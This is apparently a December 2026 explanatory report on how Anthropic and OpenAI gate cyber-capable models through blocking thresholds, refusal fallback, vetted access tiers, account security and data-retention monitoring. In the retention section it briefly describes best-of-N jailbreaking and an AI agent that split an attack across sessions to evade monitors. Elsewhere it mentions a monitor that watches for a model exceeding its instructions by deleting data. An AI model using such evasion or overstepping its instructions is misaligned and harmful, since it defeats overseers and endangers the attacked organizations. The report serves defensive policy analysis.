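Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful. Let C_block be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, and C_harm the cost of answering a harmful one. If the developer blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_block, because the block is a mistake only if the request is harmless. If the developer answers, the expected cost is *p* × C_harm. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *p* × C_harm is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_block, which rearranges to:

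*p* > C_block / (C_block + C_harm)

Suppose that answering a harmful request does 99 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a harmless one. The threshold for blocking is then a 1% chance of harm. The developer should block a request with a 2% chance of being harmful, even though 98 out of 100 such requests will be harmless. The safety margin covers requests with a 1% to 50% chance of being harmful, which the developer blocks although they are probably harmless.

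A more capable model can do more damage, so C_harm rises and the threshold falls. If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 0.1%. This is a reasonable argument for giving a stronger model a wider margin, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If nothing else changes, customers should also expect more false blocks each time a developer releases a more dangerous model.

Anthropic gives another reason for the margin. Many jailbreaks unblock only a little more than the developer intended to allow. If the margin is wide, what they unblock is likely to be harmless, because the developer was blocking it only as a precaution. The formula leaves this reason out because it takes *p* as given, whereas an attacker tries to make a harmful request look safer than it is.

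The hardest part in practice is estimating how much harm each kind of error does. Wrongly blocking a request hurts a customer, who can complain or move to a competitor, while answering a harmful one may hurt people who have no relationship with the developer, such as a hospital's patients. A company that counts only its own losses could easily set the threshold for blocking too high, or too low if it fears a scandal more than it values the defenders it turns away.

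### Why the same text can get two answers

Before reading a request, a developer can use the account alone to estimate the chance of harm, called the prior probability. The text then raises or lowers the estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after reading the text equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such text is among harmful requests than among harmless ones.

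To use invented numbers for the exploit request, suppose the threshold for blocking is a 1% probability that a request is harmful, and such text is 100 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 requests from customers the developer knows nothing about is harmful, the text raises the odds of harm from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%, so the developer should block the request. If 1 in 100,000 requests from verified testers is harmful, the same text raises the odds from 1:99,999 to 100:99,999, a probability of about 0.1%, so the developer should answer.

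The real difference is probably larger, because testers routinely ask for exploits, so the text of such a request is weaker evidence against them. Wrongly blocking a verified customer also does more harm, since a professional who can't finish a job loses more than someone who was just curious. Both are reasons to block verified customers less readily.

But verification never brings the prior probability of misuse to zero. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes criminals who take over a trusted account and approved customers who go beyond their agreed scope. If a missed harm would be a million times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking falls to about one in a million, and the verified tester's 0.1% is far above it. This is one justification for prohibiting some activities in every tier.

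The same reasoning supports tighter limits on suspicious accounts, such as OpenAI's stricter boundary for Astra. Similarly, Anthropic has said that it is working a range of "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The API might then block a customer's requests more or less often, even if the customer never applied for a tier. This could spare many ordinary developers from false blocks, but customers will find it harder to work out why a colleague got an answer and they didn't.

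### Blocks, refusal notices and fallback

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an API request, the developer's software receives not an error but a normal response with HTTP 200, the status code that ordinarily means success. The response has a field called `stop_reason` with the value `"refusal"`. A second field gives the category, such as `"cyber"`, though some refusals have none, and a third gives a short explanation for people to read. Software should rely on the category because Anthropic may change the wording of the explanation.

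A refusal can also come partway through the model's answer. Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial answer. A program that checks only for errors would miss the refusal and might save a partial patch as if it were complete.

When a classifier flags a request, customers can often get an answer from a weaker model instead, which is called fallback. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, where Opus 4.8 may answer requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 that the cyber classifiers flag. The user sees a notice, and the app labels the answer with the model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation.

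API developers have to opt in to fallback models, and only a block by a classifier triggers a fallback. Developers can accept the model that Anthropic recommends for each category or name up to three of their own, which the API tries in order. If every model on the list declines, the developer gets the last model's refusal. The response identifies the model that answered. For about an hour afterwards, the API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, to avoid another attempt that would probably fail.

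It is very important that users can see the switch to a weaker model. Suppose a hospital's IT staff ask a frontier model to check a program for flaws, and a weaker model answers without their knowledge. If the weaker model finds no flaws, the staff may think the frontier model found none and put the program into service.

Fallback to a weaker model also lowers C_block, because a customer who gets a decent answer from that model loses less from a false block. The developer can then justify a lower threshold. Fallback works well for routine debugging, but it helps much less when a researcher needs the strongest model to find a subtle flaw, and not at all when the weaker model also refuses the request.

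OpenAI's notices are less specific. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an API error, `cyber_policy`, which can mean that OpenAI has temporarily suspended access to the model after a pattern of suspicious activity. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose requests and answers OpenAI doesn't store, the same code can also mean that OpenAI has blocked one request. These customers can't tell from the code alone whether to rephrase a prompt or contact support about their account. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI lets users easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

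With GPT-6 Astra, a task can also stop for a reason unrelated to the customer's intentions. OpenAI runs a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for instance by deleting data nobody asked it to delete. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and let the task continue, but through the API, the task stops. If the hospital's tester is using an agent to try the exploit on the file-transfer server, a stop leaves the test unfinished and the agent's changes to the server in place.

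## Who can get each level of access?

As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let individuals apply for their defensive tiers but reserve their offensive tiers for organizations. The hospital's penetration tester can ask for an exploit under looser checks because the tester's employer has approval for Daybreak Red. An equally skilled tester without an employer couldn't have applied for that tier.

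### The tiers in December 2026

Anthropic offers Defense Access to people who investigate incidents, analyze malware, write rules for detecting attacks or check whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Security teams, open-source maintainers, bug-bounty hunters and independent researchers can apply. Red Team Access also covers penetration testing, red teaming, and developing exploits and offensive tools. It is for testing firms and in-house teams that mainly do offensive security work.

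Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on systems whose failure could endanger lives or disrupt markets. Help Net Security lists flight operating systems, power grids, telecom networks, interbank transfers and government administrative networks. A company doesn't qualify just by running a power grid, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access. An applicant for the top tier has to show it has permission to test such systems, and describe work it can't do with Red Team Access.

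OpenAI's standard access needs no approval and is meant for secure coding, code review and patching. Daybreak Blue covers roughly the same defensive work as Anthropic's Defense Access, and Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for vulnerability research.

| Access level | Main work | Who can apply | User limit | Main evidence | Target review time |
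|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Identity or business check, description of the work | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Business check, proof of testing work | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized | Offensive testing of critical systems | Organizations | 25 | Authority to test such systems, need for more than Red Team Access | None set |
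| OpenAI standard | Secure coding, code review, patching | Any customer | None | None | No review |
| Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches | Adults, organizations, governments | Not stated | Identity or business check, intended use | Not stated |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Businesses | Not stated | Business check, intended use | Not stated |
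| GPT-6 Cyber | Vulnerability research with a specialized model | Daybreak Red organizations | Not stated | Separate approval, verified security setup | Not stated |

Anthropic's user limits can be tighter than they look because, in its API console, every administrator of an organization counts towards the limit. If the total exceeds the limit, all of the organization's workspaces lose CVP access until the total is back within it. A company with 30 administrators therefore couldn't use Specialized Access there without removing some of them. For the two higher tiers, a company can add only members of the team named in its application. A low limit leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to steal and fewer people to supervise, but a large bank with several testing teams may find 25 or even 75 users restrictive.

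In November, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* (International Business Times) reported that Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first users of GPT-6 Cyber, and that OpenAI would open it to all approved Red customers in the following weeks. OpenAI's rules still require the separate approval.

### What applicants have to prove

Evidence is useful to a reviewer if genuine security professionals can usually supply it and impostors usually can't. No single document establishes identity, skill and good faith together, so Anthropic asks for a combination of documents, and for more evidence at the higher tiers.

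Individuals need a physical government ID, such as a passport or driver's license, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, so a stolen passport scan is much less useful to a criminal. The check makes bans harder to evade, because a banned person would need someone else's ID, and possibly a matching selfie, to return. It doesn't assess the applicant's security skills or intentions.

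An organization also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. In many countries anyone can register a company in a day or so for a small fee, so the number alone is weak evidence. Anthropic asks small testing firms without stronger credentials for a registration at least one year old, which means a criminal would have to plan a year ahead or buy an old company.

Testing firms can also cite a recent credit in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue of known flaws. A credit shows that the firm found a flaw and that the flaw was disclosed. This is probably the best evidence of good faith among the accepted proofs, because a criminal would have to give up a flaw they could exploit to get a credit. But a criminal could report a minor flaw and keep the serious ones. A credit also shows less skill than it did a few years ago, because flaws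 are getting much easier to find. Help Net Security reported that Project Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026.

Accreditation shifts some of the checking to another body. Anthropic accepts CREST (an international scheme for testing firms), CHECK (a British government scheme) and FedRAMP 3PAO status (which US authorities give to firms that assess cloud services). The accrediting body has already examined the firm and can withdraw the accreditation, so the firm has something to lose if it misuses the model. Personal certificates such as OSCP, which a tester earns by passing a practical hacking exam, are better evidence of skill than of honesty, because a talented criminal can also pass the exam.

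A redacted test report shows that a team does the kind of work it describes. It is also the easiest item to fake, because a language model can write a convincing one and the redactions hide most of what a reviewer might check. Anthropic also requires a small firm to provide certificates and public information about its services. In place of the report, the firm can offer a statement of work or a client reference, which a reviewer can check by phoning the client.

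In-house red teams have to show that their organization takes security seriously, using the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current security audit, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. They also have to name the team and its lead, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. Government red teams have to give the same confirmation. The confirmation is only a promise about future work, and the published rules don't require teams to submit each authorization. But it does mean that a team can't excuse an unauthorized test as a misunderstanding, and that someone inside the organization should be able to refuse a test.

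Anthropic's reviewers prefer sources they can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Accepting more kinds of proof nearly always lets in more impostors as well as more defenders. In an invented example, 10,000 organizations apply, of which 200 are impostors, and 60% of the genuine applicants but only 1% of the impostors hold an accreditation. Requiring accreditation admits 5,880 genuine organizations and 2 impostors, and turns away 3,920 genuine ones. If the developer also accepts certificates plus a redacted report, it admits another 3,000 genuine organizations and 40 impostors. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on how much damage an impostor could do with the model and how much the additional defenders would gain from it.

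OpenAI publishes much less about the evidence it accepts than Anthropic does. An enterprise first completes a Know Your Business check through Persona, a verification company, and then OpenAI runs its own eligibility and suitability checks. It may ask about the organization's security capabilities and planned work. A contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which sounds like a judgement of how important the applicant is. A testing firm can roughly estimate its chances of getting Red Team Access from Anthropic's list, but it would struggle to do the same for Daybreak Red.

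### A lone bug-bounty hunter

A self-employed researcher who finds flaws in companies' websites for bounties can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access as an individual from a paid plan. The researcher shows ID, describes the work and confirms basic account security, and should get a decision in about two days. Help Net Security reported that individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify, so a beginner without one might have a harder time. Anthropic counts independent bounty work as internal use, so the researcher doesn't need the extra approval required for serving customers.

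Once approved, the researcher can use Anthropic's strongest models, including Mythos, to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, but exploit development falls under Red Team Access. Bounty schemes often call for a demonstration of what an attacker could do, and that demonstration may well be a small exploit. The researcher will therefore often work near the boundary between validating a vulnerability and exploiting it.

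Setting up a company might help an individual get access. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit in a testing firm's own name and lists no minimum company age or headcount for that route, so a one-person company could apparently qualify. It would still need an Enterprise or API account and the tier's security controls, and would have to convince a reviewer that its core work is offensive testing.

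OpenAI accepts individuals aged 18 or over for Daybreak Blue. When it launched Blue and Red in August, OpenAI said approved individuals could have either tier. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although some have it as an exception. Individuals with only Blue get fewer refusals from older models, but not from newer ones.

Automated identity checks sometimes reject honest people. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Alenezi, a self-described certified bug-bounty hunter, reported an ID check that kept failing and restarting. In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reported losing access to Blue through a fault that OpenAI had confirmed, then failing the repeat check. Support staff reportedly said they couldn't change the new result. These are unverified complaints from a few users,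 so they don't show how common the problem is. But the fairness of an automated check depends on its appeals process, and people who work alone have no account manager to help them appeal.

### A ten-person testing firm

The firm the hospital hired has ten employees and tests other organizations' systems. Red Team Access isn't available on Anthropic's Team plan, so the firm needs an Enterprise or API account, and an owner or administrator has to submit the application. CREST accreditation, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name is enough to prove its work.

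Without such a credential, it has to supply all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

An established firm could probably assemble this in an afternoon, but one founded last spring would have to wait. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has been causing delays. In the meantime, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can reapply after seven days.

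Red Team Access doesn't by itself let the firm work for the hospital, because CVP approval by default covers only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. The firm also has to register its testing as a managed service, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to review this in about a week. The hospital can't avoid the wait by applying itself and lending the firm its access, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply when an organization relies on outside testers.

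The access level also depends on the client. If a power company hires the firm to attack its grid controls, the job falls under Specialized Access, even if the firm uses the same testers and methods as for the hospital.

The firm can apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Red, but an administrator must approve and submit the application. The rules on client work are unclear. OpenAI lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, which is what the firm does. But it restricts Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to third-party customers or customer-facing workflows. The most natural reading is that the firm's own staff may use Daybreak on a client's system under contract, as long as the client never uses it. However, the firm might need to join OpenAI's separate partner programme, which includes managed services. A careful firm would ask OpenAI for a written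 answer before its next job.

### Products and services for customers

Anthropic divides customer-facing uses by who controls the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff write all the prompts and review the results. The client receives only finished work, such as a report or patched code, and never sees the model's raw output. For example, the firm couldn't let a hospital client's IT staff watch Claude work.

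A constrained product, such as a code scanner, doesn't let a company's customers direct the model or see its raw output. In early October, Anthropic was only taking expressions of interest in these products. It now accepts applications, but only for defensive products with data retention switched on. All other customer products, such as a security chatbot that takes customers' instructions, are unconstrained, and Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product, and may remove a company from the program for serving customers without one.

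This order makes sense because Anthropic has vetted the testing firm and can hold it to account for what its ten employees do. The customers of an unconstrained product would be steering a less restricted model without being vetted by Anthropic, and one dishonest customer could do much of what the tiers are meant to prevent. Coding tools and other platforms that run on Claude can avoid this problem differently, by having their customers link their own accounts to Anthropic and apply for Defense or Red Team Access themselves.

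OpenAI bans ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling access, embedding it in products or passing through requests for outsiders. Its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program is for companies that want to do these things, and offers two routes that closely resemble Anthropic's first two categories. Partners can build approved capabilities into products with limited workflows and curated outputs, or their trained staff can operate the models for clients. According to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*, customers benefit from the model, but only the partner has direct access.

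Cyber Daily named Accenture, IBM, KPMG, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike among the partners, along with specialist testing companies such as NCC Group and SpecterOps. OpenAI says expressing interest doesn't guarantee a place. A ten-person firm would be competing for attention with some of the world's largest consultancies.

### Other developers

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their tiers, entry requirements and review times, but Google, Microsoft and xAI don't appear to do so for their own models. These three companies may well arrange access privately for particular customers, though a security team can't look up whether it would qualify.

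Google and Microsoft were among about 50 initial participants in Anthropic's Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). They also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, where all three CVP tiers are available, but Anthropic decides who gets each tier.

### Wide or narrow access?

In April 2026, a week after Anthropic launched Glasswing with a small group of large organizations, OpenAI argued for wide access, saying it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, which it would automate over time. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber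 tools to verified users*.

The argument is that attackers already use AI and won't wait for defenders to catch up, and that almost every organization depends on flawed software, so helping a few dozen companies leaves most targets exposed. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, who wanted access to reach beyond "the Fortune 50". But OpenAI's plan rejected both unrestricted release and restricting the technology to a few selected organizations, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

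Anthropic replied that slower access was needed to slow an arms race with hackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says more specifically that wider access would require very robust safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A small group with access can also protect many people who would never have qualified for it. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, everyone who installs the update benefits. But these fixes don't protect software that an organization wrote for itself, or a hospital that puts off installing patches.

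The two companies were arguably talking about different products. OpenAI offered thousands of people fewer refusals from its general models, while Anthropic was restricting its strongest model. OpenAI also limited its own permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a small group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers at first. TechCrunch teased OpenAI in a 30 April headline, listed among the sources in AppSec Santa (2026), for restricting access to its Cyber model after criticizing Anthropic for limiting Mythos.

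Since then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's access policies have become more alike, and Anthropic's may now be wider for individuals. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. Today a lone researcher with Defense Access and a Pro plan can use Mythos by paying for usage credits, although Defense Access loosens the safeguards only partly. The same researcher with Daybreak Blue gets standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models and can't apply for Red. Which company's programme is wider now depends on the applicant and the model.

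#### Small and independent defenders

A water company with one IT employee may meet every eligibility rule but be unable to pay for a frontier model or find time to use it. To help such organizations, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidized access along with training and technical help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* lists water systems, the electric grid, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects among the intended recipients.

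The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within about six months. The credit is valuable to a utility with a backlog of old code to review, but once it runs out, the utility will have to pay for the tool or stop using it. The training may matter more, because a list of 200 flaws doesn't help a person who has no time to fix ten. In August, Anthropic announced a smaller fund for a narrower group, with $35 million to help secure open-source software.

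Independent researchers have a different complaint. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that some researchers consider the limits on Daybreak Blue a handicap, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If open models, which require no application, are nearly as good as the restricted ones, excluding individuals from the offensive tiers hinders researchers much more than attackers.

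Providers still have a reasonable case for treating individuals more strictly. An organization usually has a manager, a legal department and colleagues who might notice if someone attacks the wrong target, and it has contracts and a reputation to lose. A person working alone has fewer such checks. That justifies asking individuals for more evidence, but it doesn't obviously justify rejecting them altogether. Someone who has been disclosing vulnerabilities for ten years is probably a lower risk than a small company that is 13 months old.

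Defenders also need to be approved before an attack begins. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Daybreak Blue closed a gap that had left responders at the AI company Hugging Face unable to use frontier models during a break-in. It closes the gap only for defenders who already have approval. Even Anthropic's two-day target is slow for a hospital whose files an intruder is already encrypting, and small organizations are the least likely to have applied in advance.

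#### Defenders outside the United States

Glasswing included foreign organizations before the US government intervened. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access when Anthropic added 150 organizations in early June. On 12 June, a US directive barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic paused both models for everyone in response, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described widespread frustration among security and technology companies. When Mythos 5 returned, only selected US-based organizations with federal approval received access, according to Newsday.

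The current CVP rules don't limit Defense or Red Team Access to American applicants. However, the reasons Anthropic gave in October for rejecting organizations could count heavily against foreign ones. Anthropic considered the laws an organization operates under and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organization to hand over its access. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic's current page no longer lists these reasons, but the company may still apply them.

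The concern about compelled access is legitimate, because an honest testing firm may be unable to refuse if its government demands the use of its account. But the firm can't fix this by supplying better evidence, and without a published list of reasons it may not learn why Anthropic rejected it. OpenAI also favors the United States, at least in timing. It started the $1 billion scheme there and planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

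### The US government's role in Specialized Access

Anthropic doesn't say which part of the US government helps it review new applications for Specialized Access, what the criteria are, or who decides if Anthropic and the government disagree. It has said it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak don't describe a joint review, although Baker told CNN that the company would take some guidance from the White House.

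Unlike a company, the government may know that an apparently ordinary testing firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, and its regulators know who is responsible for an American power grid or payment network. It is also accountable to voters, at least indirectly, which partly answers the objection that private companies shouldn't decide alone who gets powerful tools. But secret criteria weaken that benefit, because the public can't judge whether the government is choosing well or favouring its friends.

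The review also didn't apply equally to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for the models they already use. Glasswing was a defensive scheme whose members included ordinary power, water and healthcare companies. A power company that joined in June can therefore be in the tier with the fewest blocks, while a similar company that applies today will probably get Defense Access.

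To qualify, foreign operators of critical systems have to describe the activities they can't carry out with Red Team Access. For a European grid operator, this could mean telling the US government which attacks on its network it wants to rehearse, and therefore where it thinks the network is weak. Some operators will accept this to get the best available model, and others will reasonably decide to test without it.

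## What conditions come with approved access?

Approval makes an account worth stealing. If the hospital's testing firm gets Red Team Access, a criminal who takes over one of its ten accounts can request the same exploits its testers can. An employee could also misuse the access, the firm could resell it, or a tester could attack a system outside the contract. Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent these abuses with conditions on how customers sign in, where they turn the access on and what happens to the records of their work.

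### Account security

Anthropic requires organizations to attest that they have certain security controls, and higher tiers require more of them. It doesn't publish a reason for each control, so the last column of this table gives the most likely one.

| Control | Defense | Red Team | Specialized | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor sign-in | Any kind; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Stop thieves using stolen passwords |
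| API keys in the Console | Must expire within seven days; banned from 15 December 2026 | Turned off | Turned off | Limit damage from leaked keys |
| Company-domain accounts | – | Required | Required | Cut off people who leave |
| Organization-controlled devices | – | Required | Required | Keep access off personal computers |
| Outbound network controls | – | Required | Required | Limit what a tester or agent can reach |
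| Background checks | – | Required | Required | Screen out risky insiders |
| Single sign-on | – | – | Required | Manage all accounts in one place |
| Managed devices with malware protection | – | – | Required | Keep intruders off testers' computers |

Multi-factor sign-in requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A criminal can get around codes by setting up a copy of the sign-in page, waiting for an employee to enter a password and code there, and entering both on the real page within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware security key, prevent this because the key's response works only for the real site's address.

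API keys are a bigger weakness because programmers regularly leave them in shared code by accident, and anyone who finds one can use it until it expires or someone cancels it. Replacing keys every seven days limits the damage. But if a thief copies a key at a random moment in the week, it still works for three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time to write an exploit.

Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, which replaces fixed keys with short-lived credentials of limited scope, according to the company's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). The customer's own identity system verifies the program calling Claude, which then gets a temporary credential. If credentials lasted an hour, a thief who copied one would have 30 minutes on average to use it. But an intruder who controls the computer that requests credentials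 can keep getting new ones, so the rules on devices still matter.

Anthropic's programme page gives two different rules on API keys for the higher tiers. It asks Red Team and Specialized applicants to attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but its setup steps tell them to turn keys off. The stricter rule applies in the Console, because a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements. Anthropic's October page supports this reading, since it gave only Defense Access customers until 15 December to stop using keys. The seven-day wording may be outdated, or meant for customers who use Claude some other way.

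Anthropic largely has to trust the customer on many of the other controls. It can check a key setting automatically, but not whether the firm ran a background check on a tester. A background check also won't catch an insider with a clean record. The user limits on the higher tiers probably help more.

#### Hardware keys and network addresses at OpenAI

OpenAI requires a physical security key for individual Daybreak access, and gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Users must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure sign-in methods. One can be a passkey (a cryptographic credential) stored on a phone or in a password manager. The other must be a credential stored on a certified hardware key, from which it can't be copied. OpenAI checks the key's model at registration and rejects some keys.

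This protects well against remote attackers, but it is hard on users who lose their sign-in methods or recovery keys. A user who starts recovery with a saved recovery key has to wait 48 hours, and OpenAI's support staff can't shorten the wait. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Turning off Advanced Account Security can also end the user's Daybreak approval, and getting it back means repeating the identity check with no guarantee of success. Given the complaints about that check, a lone researcher would be wise to register a spare key.

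Organizations have a separate onboarding process. According to OpenAI, an organization's API requests to GPT-6 Cyber have to come from a network address on an allowlist. Someone who steals the organization's API key therefore can't use it from an address that isn't on the list. The allowlist doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who is already inside the organization's network.

#### Stolen credentials and a faulty identity check

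Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, reported that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from enterprise customers. Anthropic didn't name the customers or say whether any of them had access with reduced cyber safeguards. The cases are good evidence that the risk of stolen access is real, but they don't establish that a thief has used a gated cyber model.

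OpenAI had a different problem, a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, apologized, and asked their owners to reapply under the current requirements. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain the fault or mention any misuse, so it isn't clear whether the fault let in people who should have failed. But some people had held access that OpenAI no longer considered properly verified, even if their passwords were strong.

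### Limiting access to a team and a purpose

Anthropic's approval takes effect in the Console only after an administrator attaches it to a workspace, a division of the account with its own users and credentials. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the approval then covers only traffic from that workspace. Anthropic doesn't allow the Cyber Verification Program in the default workspace, and OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in the default project. Neither company explains why, but work tends to end up in the default when nobody has chosen another place, so unrelated applications, such as a customer chatbot, may well be running there.

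In Claude Enterprise, an administrator attaches the approval to a custom role and assigns people to it. The Team plan has no such control, so every user on an approved Team plan gets Defense Access. Anthropic tells Team customers not to serve clients from the same organization without its approval. It also counts a company's Claude and Console accounts as separate organizations, so each needs its own application.

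Anthropic advises customers to treat approval like any other privileged access. For example, a bank with all three tiers would give Specialized Access only to testers whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and none of the tiers to employees who don't do security work. OpenAI similarly recommends turning Daybreak on only for the role that needs it.

The internal-use rule guards against resale of access to unvetted users. Separate workspaces make it unlikely that a firm will expose its access by accident, but they can't stop a dishonest firm from running outsiders' prompts for a fee.

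They also can't limit which systems a tester attacks. The developer relies mainly on the contract and on noticing suspicious use to control resale and work outside the agreed scope.

### Why monitoring conflicts with zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer checks each request as it arrives and then discards it, which makes some attacks very hard to spot. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. Each attempt may look like just an odd question unless the developer can see it alongside the others.

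Attackers can also split an operation across agents and sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier sessions can't connect them to later ones.

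Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its Mythos and Fable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* doesn't list Opus or Sonnet, so ordinary customers can still use those without retention. The Cyber Verification Program requires retention for those models too, unless a customer has an exemption. This makes sense because customers in the program get fewer blocks on whichever model they use.

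The exemption is for organizations that Anthropic has allowed to use Fable or Mythos without retention. They can use every model in the program on the same terms, but only for internal work. Anthropic says this is temporary until its replacement system is ready, and can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. Although the usual real-time classifiers still apply, an exempt Red Team customer has fewer blocks and less monitoring than almost anyone else. Anthropic may have good reason to trust such a company, but a criminal who steals one of its accounts also gets fewer blocks and less monitoring.

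OpenAI approves Daybreak and zero data retention separately, and a customer can have both. For customers without zero data retention, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. But customers with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber only with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's substitute for retention.

Zero-retention arrangements have exceptions at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allowed the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under such an arrangement. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers. OpenAI may keep flagged content and have people read it if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent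 severe risks. It promises written notice first, which is fair to honest customers, though the notice also warns any who are dishonest.

### The confidentiality objection

The hospital has a good reason to dislike retention, because the testing firm's prompts may describe the layout of the hospital's network and its unfixed flaws. A month of such records would be valuable to a thief, even if no one at Anthropic looked at them.

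Banks and law firms have similar worries about client data. They may have to tell all their customers when a new company will store data, and update their contracts. Many also have rules on who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic doesn't qualify. The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, lets suppliers store personal data under certain conditions, so CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* was too sweeping when it reported that regulated companies couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. But a company's own contracts may well forbid suppliers from storing its data.

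Anthropic first responded by limiting who could see the data. By default, its staff can't read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read content flagged by automated systems, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days and doesn't train on them without permission. These protections didn't help a customer whose contracts prohibited any storage.

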